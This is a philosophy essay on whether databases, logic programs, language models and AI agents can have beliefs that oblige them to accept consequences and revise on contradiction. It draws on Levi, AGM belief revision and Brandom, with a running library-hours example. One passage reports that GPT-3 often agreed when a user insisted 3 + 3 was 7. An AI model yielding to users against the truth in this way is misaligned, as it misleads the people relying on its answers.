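# Whether artificial agents can have beliefs that oblige them to accept consequences and revise on contradiction

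## Believing a proposition and storing it

A belief is the attitude a person has when they regard something as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it in nearly those words, as do Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) in *Belief*, an entry in a newer encyclopedia of cognitive science. Most beliefs are ordinary. People believe that they have heads and that the mug is on the desk, usually without thinking about either. Many philosophers hold that even ordinary beliefs carry obligations to accept what follows from them and to change one's mind when they conflict. Computers store vast amounts of information, and some now answer questions in fluent prose, draw conclusions and act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these machines believes anything, and whether a machine that did would have the same obligations.

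A plain database might record that a town library closes on public holidays and that Monday is a public holiday. If a notice then says the library is open on Monday, the database adds it as a third record, and a search for "library" returns all three. This is not a fault, since databases are for storing and retrieving records. But a person who believed the first two records ought to have expected the library to be closed on Monday before any notice came. On reading the notice, this person ought to give up the rule, decide that Monday is not a public holiday, or dismiss the notice as a mistake. Continuing to believe all three would be a failing.

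The example assumes that the rule "closes on public holidays" covers every public holiday without exception. In ordinary talk such a rule tolerates exceptions, and a lot of sensible reasoning uses rules of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* points out that this reasoning breaks a basic principle of deductive logic, that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. If the rule allowed exceptions, the rule, the date and the notice could all be true, with Monday as the exception, though the believer would still have to give up the expectation that the library would be closed.

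### Closure, consistency and revision

People believe propositions, and a proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Logicians often model a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a world settles every question of interest in the context. The questions in the library case are whether the library closes on every public holiday, whether Monday is a public holiday, and whether the library is open on Monday. These have eight combinations of answers, but yes to all three is impossible, so seven worlds remain.

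A set of propositions is consistent if there is a world in which all of them are true. Any two of the rule, the date and the notice are consistent, but the three together are not, so a check that compares records only in pairs would miss the problem. A proposition follows from a set if it is true in every world where the whole set is true. The rule and the date are both true in only one of the seven worlds, and the library is shut on Monday in that world, so "the library is shut on Monday" follows from them. By the same definition, every proposition follows from the rule, the date and the notice together, because there is no world in which all three are true and the proposition is false. A program that answered queries with whatever its records entailed would therefore answer yes to every question once the notice arrived.

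A set of beliefs is closed if it contains everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* states closure and consistency as separate norms. The closure norm is that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs logically imply, and the consistency norm is that they ought to avoid having logically inconsistent beliefs. Someone who believes the rule and the date but has never put them together, and has no opinion about Monday, breaks the closure norm without being inconsistent. Someone who believed every proposition would satisfy the closure norm but have inconsistent beliefs.

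With two further assumptions, though, classical logic also turns the closure norm into a ban on inconsistency. The first is that disbelieving a proposition is the same as believing its negation, and the second is that nobody can believe and disbelieve the same proposition at once. A believer who holds the rule, the date and the notice, and who satisfies closure, also believes that the library is not open on Monday, and so disbelieves the notice while believing it. The second assumption rules this out, so nobody could satisfy closure while holding all three. How much closure anyone can reasonably demand of a finite mind is disputed. Philosophers debate a separate question about the closure of knowledge in connection with scepticism, namely whether someone who knows one thing thereby knows, or can come to know, what follows from it.

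Belief also comes in degrees. Credence is strength of belief, measured from 0 to 1. A person who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. The library example concerns full belief, where a person believes, disbelieves or suspends judgement.

Revision is changing one's beliefs to take in new information that conflicts with them. The usual formal model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out, represents a believer by a closed set of sentences $K$, an idealisation that the entry itself calls unrealistic. Expansion adds a sentence $p$ together with whatever then follows: $K+p=\mathrm{Cn}(K\cup\{p\})$, where $\mathrm{Cn}$ means "all the logical consequences of". Contraction, written $K\div p$, takes $p$ out, along with enough other sentences that $p$ no longer follows. Revision puts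 the two operations together:

$$K*p=(K\div\neg p)+p$$

Let $K$ contain the rule, the date and their consequences, and let $p$ be the notice. The believer must first remove "the library is not open on Monday" and at least one of the rule and the date, because together they imply that sentence. The believer then adds the notice. This standard version always accepts the new sentence, so modelling a believer who rejects the notice as a misprint requires a different model.

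The model comes partly from computer science, where programmers had long needed procedures for updating databases, and the entry uses "belief state" and "database" for the same formal object. The equations apply equally well to a person who changes her mind and a program that updates a file. They describe a successful revision but do not settle whether anyone is at fault when no revision takes place.

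### What believers do, can do and ought to do

Three claims about believers are easy to confuse: that they draw the consequences of their beliefs, that they are able to, and that they ought to. Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, make the first claim. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, reflecting on Q and on "if Q then P" typically causes someone who believes both to believe P, unless they are already committed to P's being false. Helton and Flores, whom the same entry discusses, make a claim about ability when they say that having beliefs at all requires the capacity to update them rationally. Zangwill makes a claim about obligation, holding that it is part of the essence of belief that someone who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, should believe Q.

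A system can draw a consequence without being obliged to, or fail to draw one that it should have drawn. If column B of a spreadsheet doubles column A, typing 4 into the first cell of column A makes 8 appear beside it. The spreadsheet draws the consequence every time, and if it failed to, the owner would call it broken and look for the bug. A tired person who believes that the library is closed on Mondays and that today is Monday might set off for the library anyway. That person didn't draw the consequence, but could have and should have. Experimenters can count how often a system draws a conclusion, and can use hints to test whether it is able to, but neither result establishes that it ought to. The results can still matter to the obligation, because many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", and it would be odd to blame a system for ignoring a contradiction if it had no ability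 to respond to one.

### Carrying information without believing it

Human beliefs are also stored most of the time, so storage is not what disqualifies the database. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. The belief may be at the front of her mind ("occurrent") while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. The rest of the time it is a "standing" belief, which means, on the view that beliefs are mental representations, that she has its content stored.

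Many things hold information without believing anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) mentions a dictionary, from which a reader can learn about the world, and tracks in the snow, from which a walker can learn what wildlife has passed. It seems wrong to say that the dictionary knows what its reader learns, and plainly wrong to say so of the snow. The beliefs belong to the reader and the walker. People can also believe things they haven't stored separately. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end, and no brain has room for a separate entry for each. A common explanation is that people hold such beliefs implicitly, because they can derive them quickly from something they have stored.

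A stored record needs something more to be a belief, and philosophers differ over what. Those who take beliefs to be inner representations say the record must play the right role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a robot that stores a sentence giving the chemical formula of water. To count as a belief, the sentence must be available for relevant inferences and for working out how to get what the robot wants. Dispositionalists care less about the inner record and more about what the subject is inclined to do, such as act as if P were true, show surprise if P turns out false, or assent to Q once someone shows that P implies it. Dennett, an interpretationist, asks whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system captures a pattern in its behaviour that would otherwise be hard to see, and he accepts that a sophisticated enough chess computer would pass this test. The library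 database has no beliefs on any of these accounts, because its records are only retrieved when someone searches for them. Whether a state that plays the right role also brings obligations is a further question. Most of these accounts are compatible with the view that it does, but functionalism on its own describes only the typical causes and effects of mental states.

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of not being rational. An arational thing, like the toaster in their example, is not subject to rational norms. An irrational thing is subject to the norms and breaks them, like a person with contradictory beliefs. A toaster that burns the bread is defective, but it has not reasoned badly. The library database is arational, like the toaster, while the person who goes on believing the rule, the date and the notice is irrational. Calling a chatbot irrational because it contradicts itself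 therefore assumes that rational norms apply to it, which is the point in dispute.

Computer scientists often use "rational" in a weaker sense, for any system that does what it is supposed to do, and the database is rational by that standard. The norms in dispute govern internal states and how they fit together. Some are synchronic and concern beliefs held at one time, such as the norm against believing the rule, the date and the notice all at once. Others are diachronic and concern how beliefs change, for instance in the minutes after the notice arrives. A norm of coherence can require a change without specifying how to make it, and here it requires only that the agent revise at least one of the three beliefs.

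### The artificial systems

A database stores records and returns those that match a query. A logic-based reasoner also applies rules of inference. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed an early design called the "advice taker", a program that would take in sentences of a formal language, draw immediate conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusion that was a command. It was meant to let people improve the program's behaviour just by telling it things. McCarthy defines a program as having common sense if it deduces, without prompting, a "sufficiently wide class" of the obvious consequences of what it is told and already knows. Given the rule and the date, an advice taker should deduce that the library is shut on Monday. But the definition only requires drawing consequences, so a program could satisfy it and also accept the notice without resolving the contradiction.

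Language models work differently. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe them as neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text plausibly but poor at following instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of prompts and responses, and on human rankings of its answers, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. No file inside the network lists facts about libraries. Whatever it has learned about them is in its weights, and the rule, the date and the notice would normally reach it as text in a prompt. A base model may well continue that text sensibly. But if the text reads as if a muddled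 narrator wrote it, the most likely continuation may be muddled too, and a base model that produces it has done what its training rewarded. Hofweber and colleagues think fine-tuning can change this enough to matter for belief.

Fluent answers alone don't settle whether a language model believes anything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations only by looking up each reply in a giant stored table of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner answer that language models are not literally Blockheads, because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. This rules out the crudest comparison with a database, but whether the models have beliefs is still disputed. Millière and Buckner's survey of the debate includes sceptics who regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category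 mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence of inner representations but doubt that these amount to full beliefs, partly because a model's answers shift with the wording of the prompt. Cappelen and Dever argue that a system which really answers questions must have the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes.

An artificial agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions, and today it is often a language model joined to tools, databases and a memory. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this memory as the ability to keep, organise and selectively recall information across interactions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts it with retrieval from a fixed body of documents, because an agent's memory persists and changes with experience. If such an agent is asked to plan the return of a library book on Monday, its memory may hold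 the rule and the date from earlier conversations, and a web search may turn up the notice. What it does next depends on which records it retrieves and how the model interprets them. Du treats the handling of contradictions as an engineering matter, alongside response times and privacy. Engineers have a reason to resolve contradictions, since an agent that relies on an outdated record gives bad advice. But the publisher of a railway timetable has the same sort of reason to correct a misprint, so having this reason does not by itself show that the agent was irrational.

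Each of these systems therefore raises two questions. Can rational norms bind the system, or do they apply to it no more than to a toaster, however capable the system becomes? If they can bind it, where does the obligation come from?

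## Levi's view: belief obliges the believer to accept what follows

Isaac Levi, who taught philosophy at Columbia University, held that to believe something fully is to undertake to accept everything that follows from it. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, compares this undertaking to a promise, but warns that the two differ in important ways. People who promise to return a book on Friday and then forget have still promised. Similarly, someone who believes the library's rule and the date is bound to accept that the library will be closed on Monday, whether or not they have thought about it.

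### Commitment and performance

Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, represents a person's state of full belief by a closed set of sentences, the same $K$ that appears in the usual model of revision. $K$ represents what the person is committed to, not what they actually think. If a sentence $h$ is in $K$, the person is committed to judging $h$ true and to ruling out that it might be false. They may fail to do this because they lack memory or computing capacity, or because they are upset. They are still committed, and they are obliged "to undertake steps to improve" their performance.

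Levi distinguishes three things we can mean when we say that Jones believes that Bill is the father of Joe. It can mean that Jones is committed to having the dispositions that go with the belief, such as the disposition to say yes when asked whether Bill is Joe's father, or to invite Joe to a party for all of Bill's children. It can mean that Jones has some of these dispositions, and so at least partly fulfils the commitment. Or it can mean that he has displayed them, by answering the question or by thinking to himself that Bill is Joe's father.

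Jones then learns that Joe is married to Sue. This commits him to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, though he may not have worked this out. When he does work it out, his commitments stay the same and only his performance improves. Most people would call both events changes of belief, but only the first changes what Jones is bound to accept, so it makes sense to ask whether he had good reason to accept that Joe and Sue are married. Working out that Bill is Sue's father-in-law needs no further evidence. If Jones can't do it, Hinzen's *The mind we do not change* lists therapy, training and prosthetic devices as the remedies on Levi's view.

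Levi compares $K$ to an equilibrium in thermodynamics or in the economics of consumer demand. It is the state people would be in if they fulfilled all their commitments, and nobody ever reaches it. The theory compares one equilibrium with the next and leaves out the mental steps between them. Levi admits that it predicts behaviour badly. He intends it as a standard people can use to see what they need to improve.

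### Certain now, correctable later

Full belief also determines which possibilities a person has to take into account. A sentence is a "serious possibility" for someone if it is consistent with their $K$. A person who fully believes the rule and the date should plan Monday on the basis that the library will be shut and give no weight to the logical possibility that it will be open. As Olsson explains, Levi wanted one standard of serious possibility for both theory and practice, so nobody may treat a matter as settled in an argument but unsettled when making plans.

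Full belief is stronger than a credence of 1. Levi gives the example of a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The probability that the game ends after finitely many tosses is 1, but it might never end. Levi calls a person who assigns that probability and still allows for an endless game "almost certain" that the game will end. Someone who fully believed it would end would have ruled out an endless game.

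Everything in $K$ is therefore certain from the believer's point of view, including the opening hours of a library. Levi holds that this certainty is compatible with openness to correction. Tamminga (2003), in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, quotes the slogan, "Certainty does not imply incorrigibility." People can be sure that they are right and still accept that they may later have good reason to change their minds. That reason can't be that the belief might be false, because holding a belief fully means having ruled that out.

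Tamminga finds two reasons that Levi allows for giving up a belief. First, an observation may contradict what the believer already holds, and an inconsistent $K$ is useless because it no longer separates what is possible from what isn't. Second, a rival theory may explain something that the current one can't, and the believer may suspend judgement between them to give the rival a fair hearing. Levi exempts logic, mathematics and a few principles of inquiry, which believers never give up.

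A person whose main aim was to reach the complete truth eventually would never give up anything they were now certain of, for fear of not getting it back. Olsson reports that Levi's solution is that believers should avoid accepting a falsehood at their next change of belief, and should not worry about what they might come to believe several changes later.

Levi also says how people may become certain in the first place. Reading a notice or asking an expert is what he calls routine expansion: the believer has adopted a source as reliable and takes in whatever it delivers. In deliberate expansion, the believer weighs up possible answers to a question. Tamminga gives the rule for this. Let $Q(\varphi)$ be the believer's credence in an answer $\varphi$, let $M(\varphi)$ measure how much information they would gain by rejecting it, and let $q$, between 0 and 1, be their boldness. They should reject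 $\varphi$ exactly when

$$Q(\varphi)<q\,M(\varphi)$$

Suppose a reader knows that a book is on the first floor, on the second floor or in the basement, with credences of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and that the three answers are equally informative, so that $M$ is one third for each. With $q=0.3$ the threshold is 0.1, and the reader rejects both the second floor and the basement. With $q=0.15$ the threshold is 0.05, and the reader rejects only the basement. The bolder reader, with $q=0.3$, runs a 10% risk of error, but after concluding that the book is on the first floor, no longer treats any other location as a serious possibility. If the reader then finds the first-floor shelf empty, that observation contradicts the reader's beliefs, and the reader has to give something up.

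### The logic of changing one's mind

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson worked out what it takes for something to go. Their paper *On the logic of theory change* (1985) gave the subject its standard theory, which people call the AGM model after the three initials. Expansion is easy, since the believer only adds a sentence and its consequences. Contraction is harder because there is usually more than one way to do it. The model therefore sets conditions, or postulates, that any acceptable contraction must meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six basic ones:

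| Contraction | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result is closed. | $K\div p=\mathrm{Cn}(K\div p)$ |
| Success | The believer no longer holds $p$, unless $p$ is a logical truth. | If $p\notin\mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $p\notin\mathrm{Cn}(K\div p)$ |
| Inclusion | Nothing new comes in. | $K\div p\subseteq K$ |
| Vacuity | If the believer did not hold $p$, nothing changes. | If $p\notin\mathrm{Cn}(K)$, then $K\div p=K$ |
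| Extensionality | Giving up logically equivalent sentences has the same result. | If $p\leftrightarrow q\in\mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K\div p=K\div q$ |
| Recovery | Putting $p$ back restores everything lost with it. | $K\subseteq(K\div p)+p$ |

One procedure for removing $p$ from $K$ is to find every largest possible subset of $K$ that does not imply $p$, select the best of these subsets, and keep only what the selected ones have in common. A theorem shows that the contractions produced this way are exactly those that meet all six postulates.

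Revision then needs no separate theory. The equation $K*p=(K\div\neg p)+p$, which defines it, is known as the Levi identity: to revise by $p$, first give up not-$p$, then add $p$. The order matters. If the believer added a conflicting $p$ first, the closed set would contain every sentence and so keep no trace of what they used to believe. Revisions defined in this way meet six postulates of their own:

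| Revision | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result is closed. | $K*p=\mathrm{Cn}(K*p)$ |
| Success | The believer accepts $p$. | $p\in K*p$ |
| Inclusion | Nothing comes in that expansion would not have brought in. | $K*p\subseteq K+p$ |
| Vacuity | If $p$ conflicts with nothing, revision is just expansion. | If $\neg p\notin K$, then $K*p=K+p$ |
| Consistency | The result is consistent if $p$ is. | If $p$ is consistent, so is $K*p$ |
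| Extensionality | Revising by logically equivalent sentences has the same result. | If $p\leftrightarrow q\in\mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K*p=K*q$ |

Success is the most controversial of these, because it requires the believer to accept any new sentence, however unlikely. Levi himself thinks AGM revision plays only a marginal role in real changes of mind. People who are certain that the library will be shut on Monday have no reason to add the belief that it will be open. If a notice leads them to believe this anyway, their beliefs contradict each other, and one way to resolve the contradiction is to reject what the notice says.

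### The library again

Someone who believes the rule and the date has narrowed the seven possible worlds to the one in which both are true and the library is shut on Monday. To stop believing that it is shut, they must let back in at least one of the three worlds where it is open. Only the rule is true in the first of these, only the date in the second, and neither in the third. They can let back in any one, any two or all three, which makes seven possible contractions. Adding the notice then eliminates the world in which the library is shut.

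| Worlds let back in | What the believer holds after accepting the notice |
|---|---|
| Only the rule true | The rule stands, and Monday is not a public holiday. |
| Only the date true | Monday is a public holiday, and the rule is false. |
| Neither true | The rule is false, and Monday is not a public holiday. |
| Only the rule true; only the date true | Exactly one of the two is true, but the believer can't say which. |
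| Only the rule true; neither true | Monday is not a public holiday, and the rule is in doubt. |
| Only the date true; neither true | The rule is false, and the date is in doubt. |
| All three | The rule and the date are not both true, and nothing more. |

All seven meet the basic postulates, even the one in which the believer decides that both the rule and the date are false, although one mistake would have explained the notice. This is less of a problem for Levi than it may seem, because his *Rationality and commitment* (1997) treats principles of rationality as weak constraints on coherence, which leave people to settle most questions by inquiry.

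To narrow the choice, Gärdenfors proposed that believers rank their beliefs by "entrenchment", meaning how useful each one is in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. Levi's believer needs some ranking other than probability, since everything in $K$ already has a credence of 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, with $p\le q$ for "$p$ is at most as entrenched as $q$", the ranking obeys five rules:

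- Transitivity: if $p\le q$ and $q\le s$, then $p\le s$.
- Dominance: if $p$ implies $q$, then $p\le q$. Nobody can give up $q$ and keep a sentence that implies it.
- Conjunctiveness: either $p\le(p\land q)$ or $q\le(p\land q)$, so a conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker half.
- Minimality: if $K$ is consistent, the sentences outside it are exactly those at the bottom.
- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

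When believers give up $p$, and $p$ is not a logical truth, they keep a belief $q$ exactly when $p<(p\lor q)$. In the library case, they keep the rule when "if the library is open on Monday, the rule is still true" is more entrenched than "the library is not open on Monday". The test for the date is the same, with the date in place of the rule. The rule and the date can't both pass, because the two conditionals together imply that the library is not open on Monday. By conjunctiveness and dominance, at least one of the conditionals is therefore no more entrenched than that sentence. If neither belief passes, believers give up both.

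Gärdenfors thought that laws should generally outrank single facts because they explain more. Here, that would mean keeping the rule and concluding that Monday isn't a public holiday. I suspect few librarians would agree, since public holidays are easy to look up and libraries do make exceptions. The ranking has to come from what the believer knows about libraries and calendars, and the logic only determines how to revise the beliefs once they are ranked.

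All seven outcomes in the table accept the notice, but Levi's believer doesn't have to. Tamminga describes three responses. Believers can doubt the source, so that they again expect the library to be closed and stop believing that the library's notices are reliable. They can doubt their earlier beliefs, which leads to one of the outcomes in the table. Or they can doubt both and keep only the beliefs that the first two responses share. If doubting their earlier beliefs would have meant giving up the rule, they still believe that Monday is a public holiday but suspend judgement on whether the library will be open.

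Levi's theory still has trouble explaining how a believer gets out of a contradiction. An inconsistent $K$ can't guide any inquiry, including one into how to repair $K$. Olsson pressed this objection, and Levi changed his theory in response, so that people now leave an inconsistent state by routine, without deliberating. Tamminga raises the related puzzle of how believers in such a state can remember what they believed before. A program could get around this by saving a copy of its earlier state before reading the notice, but the copy would be separate from $K$.

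### The trouble with recovery

Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. It works well for a person who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again, since she regains her original beliefs. In one counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source later confirms that she did have a child. According to recovery, the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only source for this is a novel.

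The library example shows why this happens. Suppose a rumour that the library will open on Monday leads a believer to suspend judgement about Monday and give up the rule that the library closes on every public holiday. Because the rule was in $K$, so was "if the library is shut on Monday, the rule is true". That conditional does not support the belief that the library will be shut, so a contraction that loses as little as possible keeps the conditional. The believer then hears that a burst pipe has closed the library all Monday. Together with the conditional, this news implies the rule, so the believer becomes certain of the rule again.

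One remedy is to work with a belief base, a list of the beliefs that a person holds independently and from which the rest follow. If the rule is on the list and the conditional isn't, giving up the rule removes both. Truth maintenance programs, which record the reasons for each belief, handle such leftovers differently. For closed sets there is no agreed remedy. "Severe withdrawal", perhaps the most plausible attempt, has the odd result that for any two beliefs other than logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. If a scholar can stop believing that her car is outside and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then she can't give up the belief about Shakespeare without also losing the one about her car.

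Two people can have the same $K$ and be right to change it differently, because they hold its contents for different reasons. So $K$ doesn't settle what a person is bound to accept after a change of mind, as it ought to if it is the full list of their commitments.

### An obligation nobody can meet

Nobody could believe everything in $K$, and an obligation that nobody can meet seems pointless. Gilbert Harman raises this objection, among others, to closure norms. Levi answers that limited agents have an obligation they can act on. They should fulfil their commitments when called upon, and when they can't, they should look for ways to improve their abilities. Similarly, a proofreader can rarely catch every misprint in a long book, but she should still correct the ones she finds and get new glasses if poor eyesight makes her miss others.

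In a passage Hinzen quotes from *The Covenant of Reason*, Levi argues against lowering the standard to something people can reach. However far philosophers weaken the principles of rationality, he says, some situation will be complex or stressful enough that people fail to meet them, and the weakening will continue until nothing interesting is left. This is a good argument against setting the standard at whatever people happen to manage. It is much weaker against a fixed but modest standard, such as accepting the consequences that bear on the question at hand and that one has time to work out. People would sometimes fail to meet that standard too, but that would be no more reason to abandon it than their failure to meet closure is a reason to abandon closure.

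The proofreader comparison also makes Levi's view look better than it is. Every misprint she removes improves the book, but some commitments are not worth working out. A person who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", and to the same sentence with any other name in place of Dickens. Levi writes of fulfilling commitments "when requested", which helps here because nobody will ask for these consequences.

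Olsson worries instead about whether commitments influence what people believe. Levi introduced commitments partly to answer philosophers such as Quine, who took beliefs to be dispositions that the world produces in people. If that is all beliefs are, people don't control them enough to have to justify changing them. Levi replied that people do control their commitments. Olsson objects that the theory has no bearing on actual inquiry unless taking on a commitment makes a person more likely to believe accordingly, and Quine's side would deny that commitments have this effect. The objection seems answerable for human beings, since people who resolve to treat a question as settled often do stop reopening it, but experiments would have to show whether commitments have a similar effect in a machine.

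### What a machine would need

On Levi's account, whether a machine has commitments depends on whether it is bound by what it holds. Satisfying the equations of belief change isn't enough, since a file that a program updates by them has no commitments. It isn't necessary either, since people have commitments without satisfying the equations.

Suppose a chatbot says that Bill is Joe's father, puts Joe on the list for the party, and, on hearing that Joe has married Sue, calls Bill her father-in-law. It shares many of Jones's dispositions, but Levi would not count this as enough for a commitment. Dispositions fulfil a commitment, and a person can have the commitment without them. Levi makes the same distinction for credences, saying that a plan for changing them in the light of new beliefs "is not a disposition at all" but an undertaking. Adding more dispositions would not change this. Fleig-Goldstein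 (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, points out that someone disposed to become a compulsive user of social media need not think that they ought to be one. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein says that committed agents must be prepared to criticise themselves, or accept criticism, when they fall short, and to try to do better.

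In a remark that Hinzen cites, Levi says that norms of rationality are not "blueprints for rational automata". The remark rests on his view that deliberation crowds out prediction, so people who are already certain what they will choose have nothing left to decide. If an automaton always followed the norms, one could predict its choices from them, and it would have no use for them as guidance. Hinzen takes the remark to mean that the norms are not intended for robots, and objects that how robots differ from people is a question for empirical research, since deliberation too is a process that one can describe by its function.

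I think the remark excludes less than Hinzen supposes. It counts against an automaton that never makes mistakes, and no existing AI system is like that. A program that made mistakes, recognised them as mistakes and worked to avoid them would be closer to Levi's agent than a flawless one. The agent doesn't need a human brain either, because, as Hinzen notes, Levi's view extends to institutions and governments, although these take on commitments through people who act for them.

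Hinzen's other objection is more fundamental. People who know the grammar of their language still lose track of very long sentences. Linguists explain this by saying that limited memory keeps people from fully using their competence, and this explanation doesn't require any obligation. A theorem prover that runs out of memory also falls short of what its rules allow, and nobody thinks it has broken a commitment. So a gap between what a system's beliefs imply and what it concludes is not evidence of commitment. Any such evidence has to come from how the system responds to the gap.

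Fleig-Goldstein proposes testing whether a system is committed to a goal by changing its limitations, by giving it more memory, less time or misleading information, and seeing whether it changes its methods to keep doing as well as it can. If it does, it is committed to the goal, and the conditions under which it breaks down are the limits of that commitment. GPT-3, an early language model, would often agree when a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, while its successor GPT-4 held to 6. Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a real but limited commitment to rational norms. By contrast, some image generators, asked for a room with no elephant, drew one with an elephant, apologised, and drew another elephant. Newer models handle such requests better but make similar mistakes elsewhere.

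Sticking to 6 is weak evidence, since a model could do it just from a disposition not to back down on sums. The test is also lenient. Fleig-Goldstein says that a system that adapts in this way towards winning at chess is committed to winning. But a well-made chess program already searches less deeply when its clock is short, and it is hard to see what obligation it has taken on. Levi would want the system to treat falling short as its own failure.

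An agent's handling of a correction could provide better evidence. Suppose an agent with the rule and the date in its memory plans a trip to the library for Monday, and the user points out that it will be shut. The agent might save "shut on Monday" as a new fact and change the plan, treating as new information something it was already obliged to accept. Or it might recognise that the rule and the date already implied the closure, and from then on check its plans against both, including plans for other libraries and other holidays, even when nobody is there to correct it.

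## Brandom's view: belief as a position others can hold the believer to

For Levi, a person who fully believes something is bound by their own undertaking, so even someone living alone could have commitments. The American philosopher Robert Brandom also treats beliefs as commitments, but in *Making It Explicit* (1994) he argues that commitments exist only where people hold one another to what they say.

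Brandom compares asserting something to enlisting in the eighteenth-century British army. A man could enlist by accepting a coin from a recruiting officer, which people called taking the queen's shilling. Some recruiters offered the coin in taverns to men who had no idea what accepting it meant. These men had still enlisted, because the army could now court-martial them if they left. Similarly, a woman who says that the library closes on public holidays gives other people the right to treat her as committed to that claim, to draw conclusions from it and to ask for her reasons.

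### Keeping score

On Brandom's account, everyone in a conversation keeps a score for everyone else. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes the simplest version as a list of the claims a person is committed to, with a star beside each one that the person is also entitled to. To be entitled to a claim is to have adequate grounds for it. Speakers start out entitled to what they assert. They lose the entitlement if someone makes an appropriate challenge, and can regain it by giving a reason or by deferring to someone else. Three relations between claims determine how the score changes:

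- An inference preserves commitment if being committed to the premises counts as being committed to the conclusion.
- An inference preserves entitlement if being entitled to the premises counts, unless something else interferes, as being entitled to the conclusion.
- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

In MacFarlane's example, Tom says that boysenberries are red. Jill adds "boysenberries are coloured" to his list, whether or not Tom has thought of it. If she has starred "red" and takes redness to be good evidence that the berries are edible, she also stars "edible", unless Tom is committed to something that conflicts with it. If Tom has also said that boysenberries are blue, Jill removes the stars from both "red" and "blue".

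What follows from a claim depends on which other beliefs the scorekeeper combines with it. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, repeats Brandom's example of a red berry, which is probably ripe if it is a raspberry and unripe if it is a blackberry. Suppose Tom calls a berry red and thinks it is a raspberry, while Jill knows it is a blackberry. Brandom allows Jill to score Tom's claim using either his other beliefs or her own. She can say that the claim commits him to the berry being ripe, given his beliefs, or to its being unripe, given hers, even though he would deny that it is unripe.

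A parrot can learn to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, perhaps as reliably as a human observer. Brandom says that the parrot still makes no claim, because it doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green". A human reporter makes all these connections in practice. The parrot, like the library database, can inform people without being committed to anything. McCarthy's advice taker would get further, since it would work out that the library is shut on Monday. To count as a speaker, it would also have to treat the notice as threatening its entitlement to what it had already accepted.

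Suppose Cora is planning a trip to the library and keeps score for two friends. Ana tells her that the library closes on every public holiday and that Monday is one. Ben has seen the notice and tells Cora that the library is open on Monday. Ana and Ben then meet.

| What happens | Ana's commitments | Ben's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells Cora the rule and the date | rule ★, date ★, shut on Monday ★ | none |
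| Ben tells Cora about the notice | rule ★, date ★, shut on Monday ★ | open on Monday ★ |
| Ana hears about the notice and believes it, but withdraws nothing | rule, date, shut on Monday, open on Monday | open on Monday ★ |
| Ana withdraws the rule | date ★, open on Monday ★ | open on Monday ★ |

After the second step, Cora can count both friends as entitled to what they say, although they can't both be right. But she can't say that both know what they claim, because for Brandom, saying that someone knows something means crediting them with a commitment and an entitlement and also endorsing the claim oneself.

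When Ben tells Ana about the notice, he challenges her claim that the library will be shut. She could reply that the notice is last year's, but she believes him and keeps all her other beliefs, so Cora has no reason to rely on her about Monday. When Ana withdraws the rule, she is no longer committed to "shut on Monday", since she was committed to that only as a consequence of the rule.

The third row of the table follows MacFarlane's way of scoring, in which Ana loses every star when her commitments conflict. In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2009) argues that Brandom can't have meant this, because Brandom allows that someone with incompatible commitments may still be entitled to one of them. Laurier would say instead that entitlement to one of two incompatible claims rules out entitlement to the other. His reading fits the library case better, because if Ana looked up the date on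 an official calendar, she is still entitled to say that Monday is a public holiday, even if she was careless in believing Ben.

### Whether a commitment is an obligation

Brandom says that commitment and entitlement correspond to obligation and permission. Laurier shows that the comparison fails. People are permitted to do whatever they are obliged to do, but they often commit themselves to claims without being entitled to them. A commitment doesn't always supply a reason either. Someone who has said that he will kill his neighbour is committed to doing it, but it seems false that this gives him a reason to do it.

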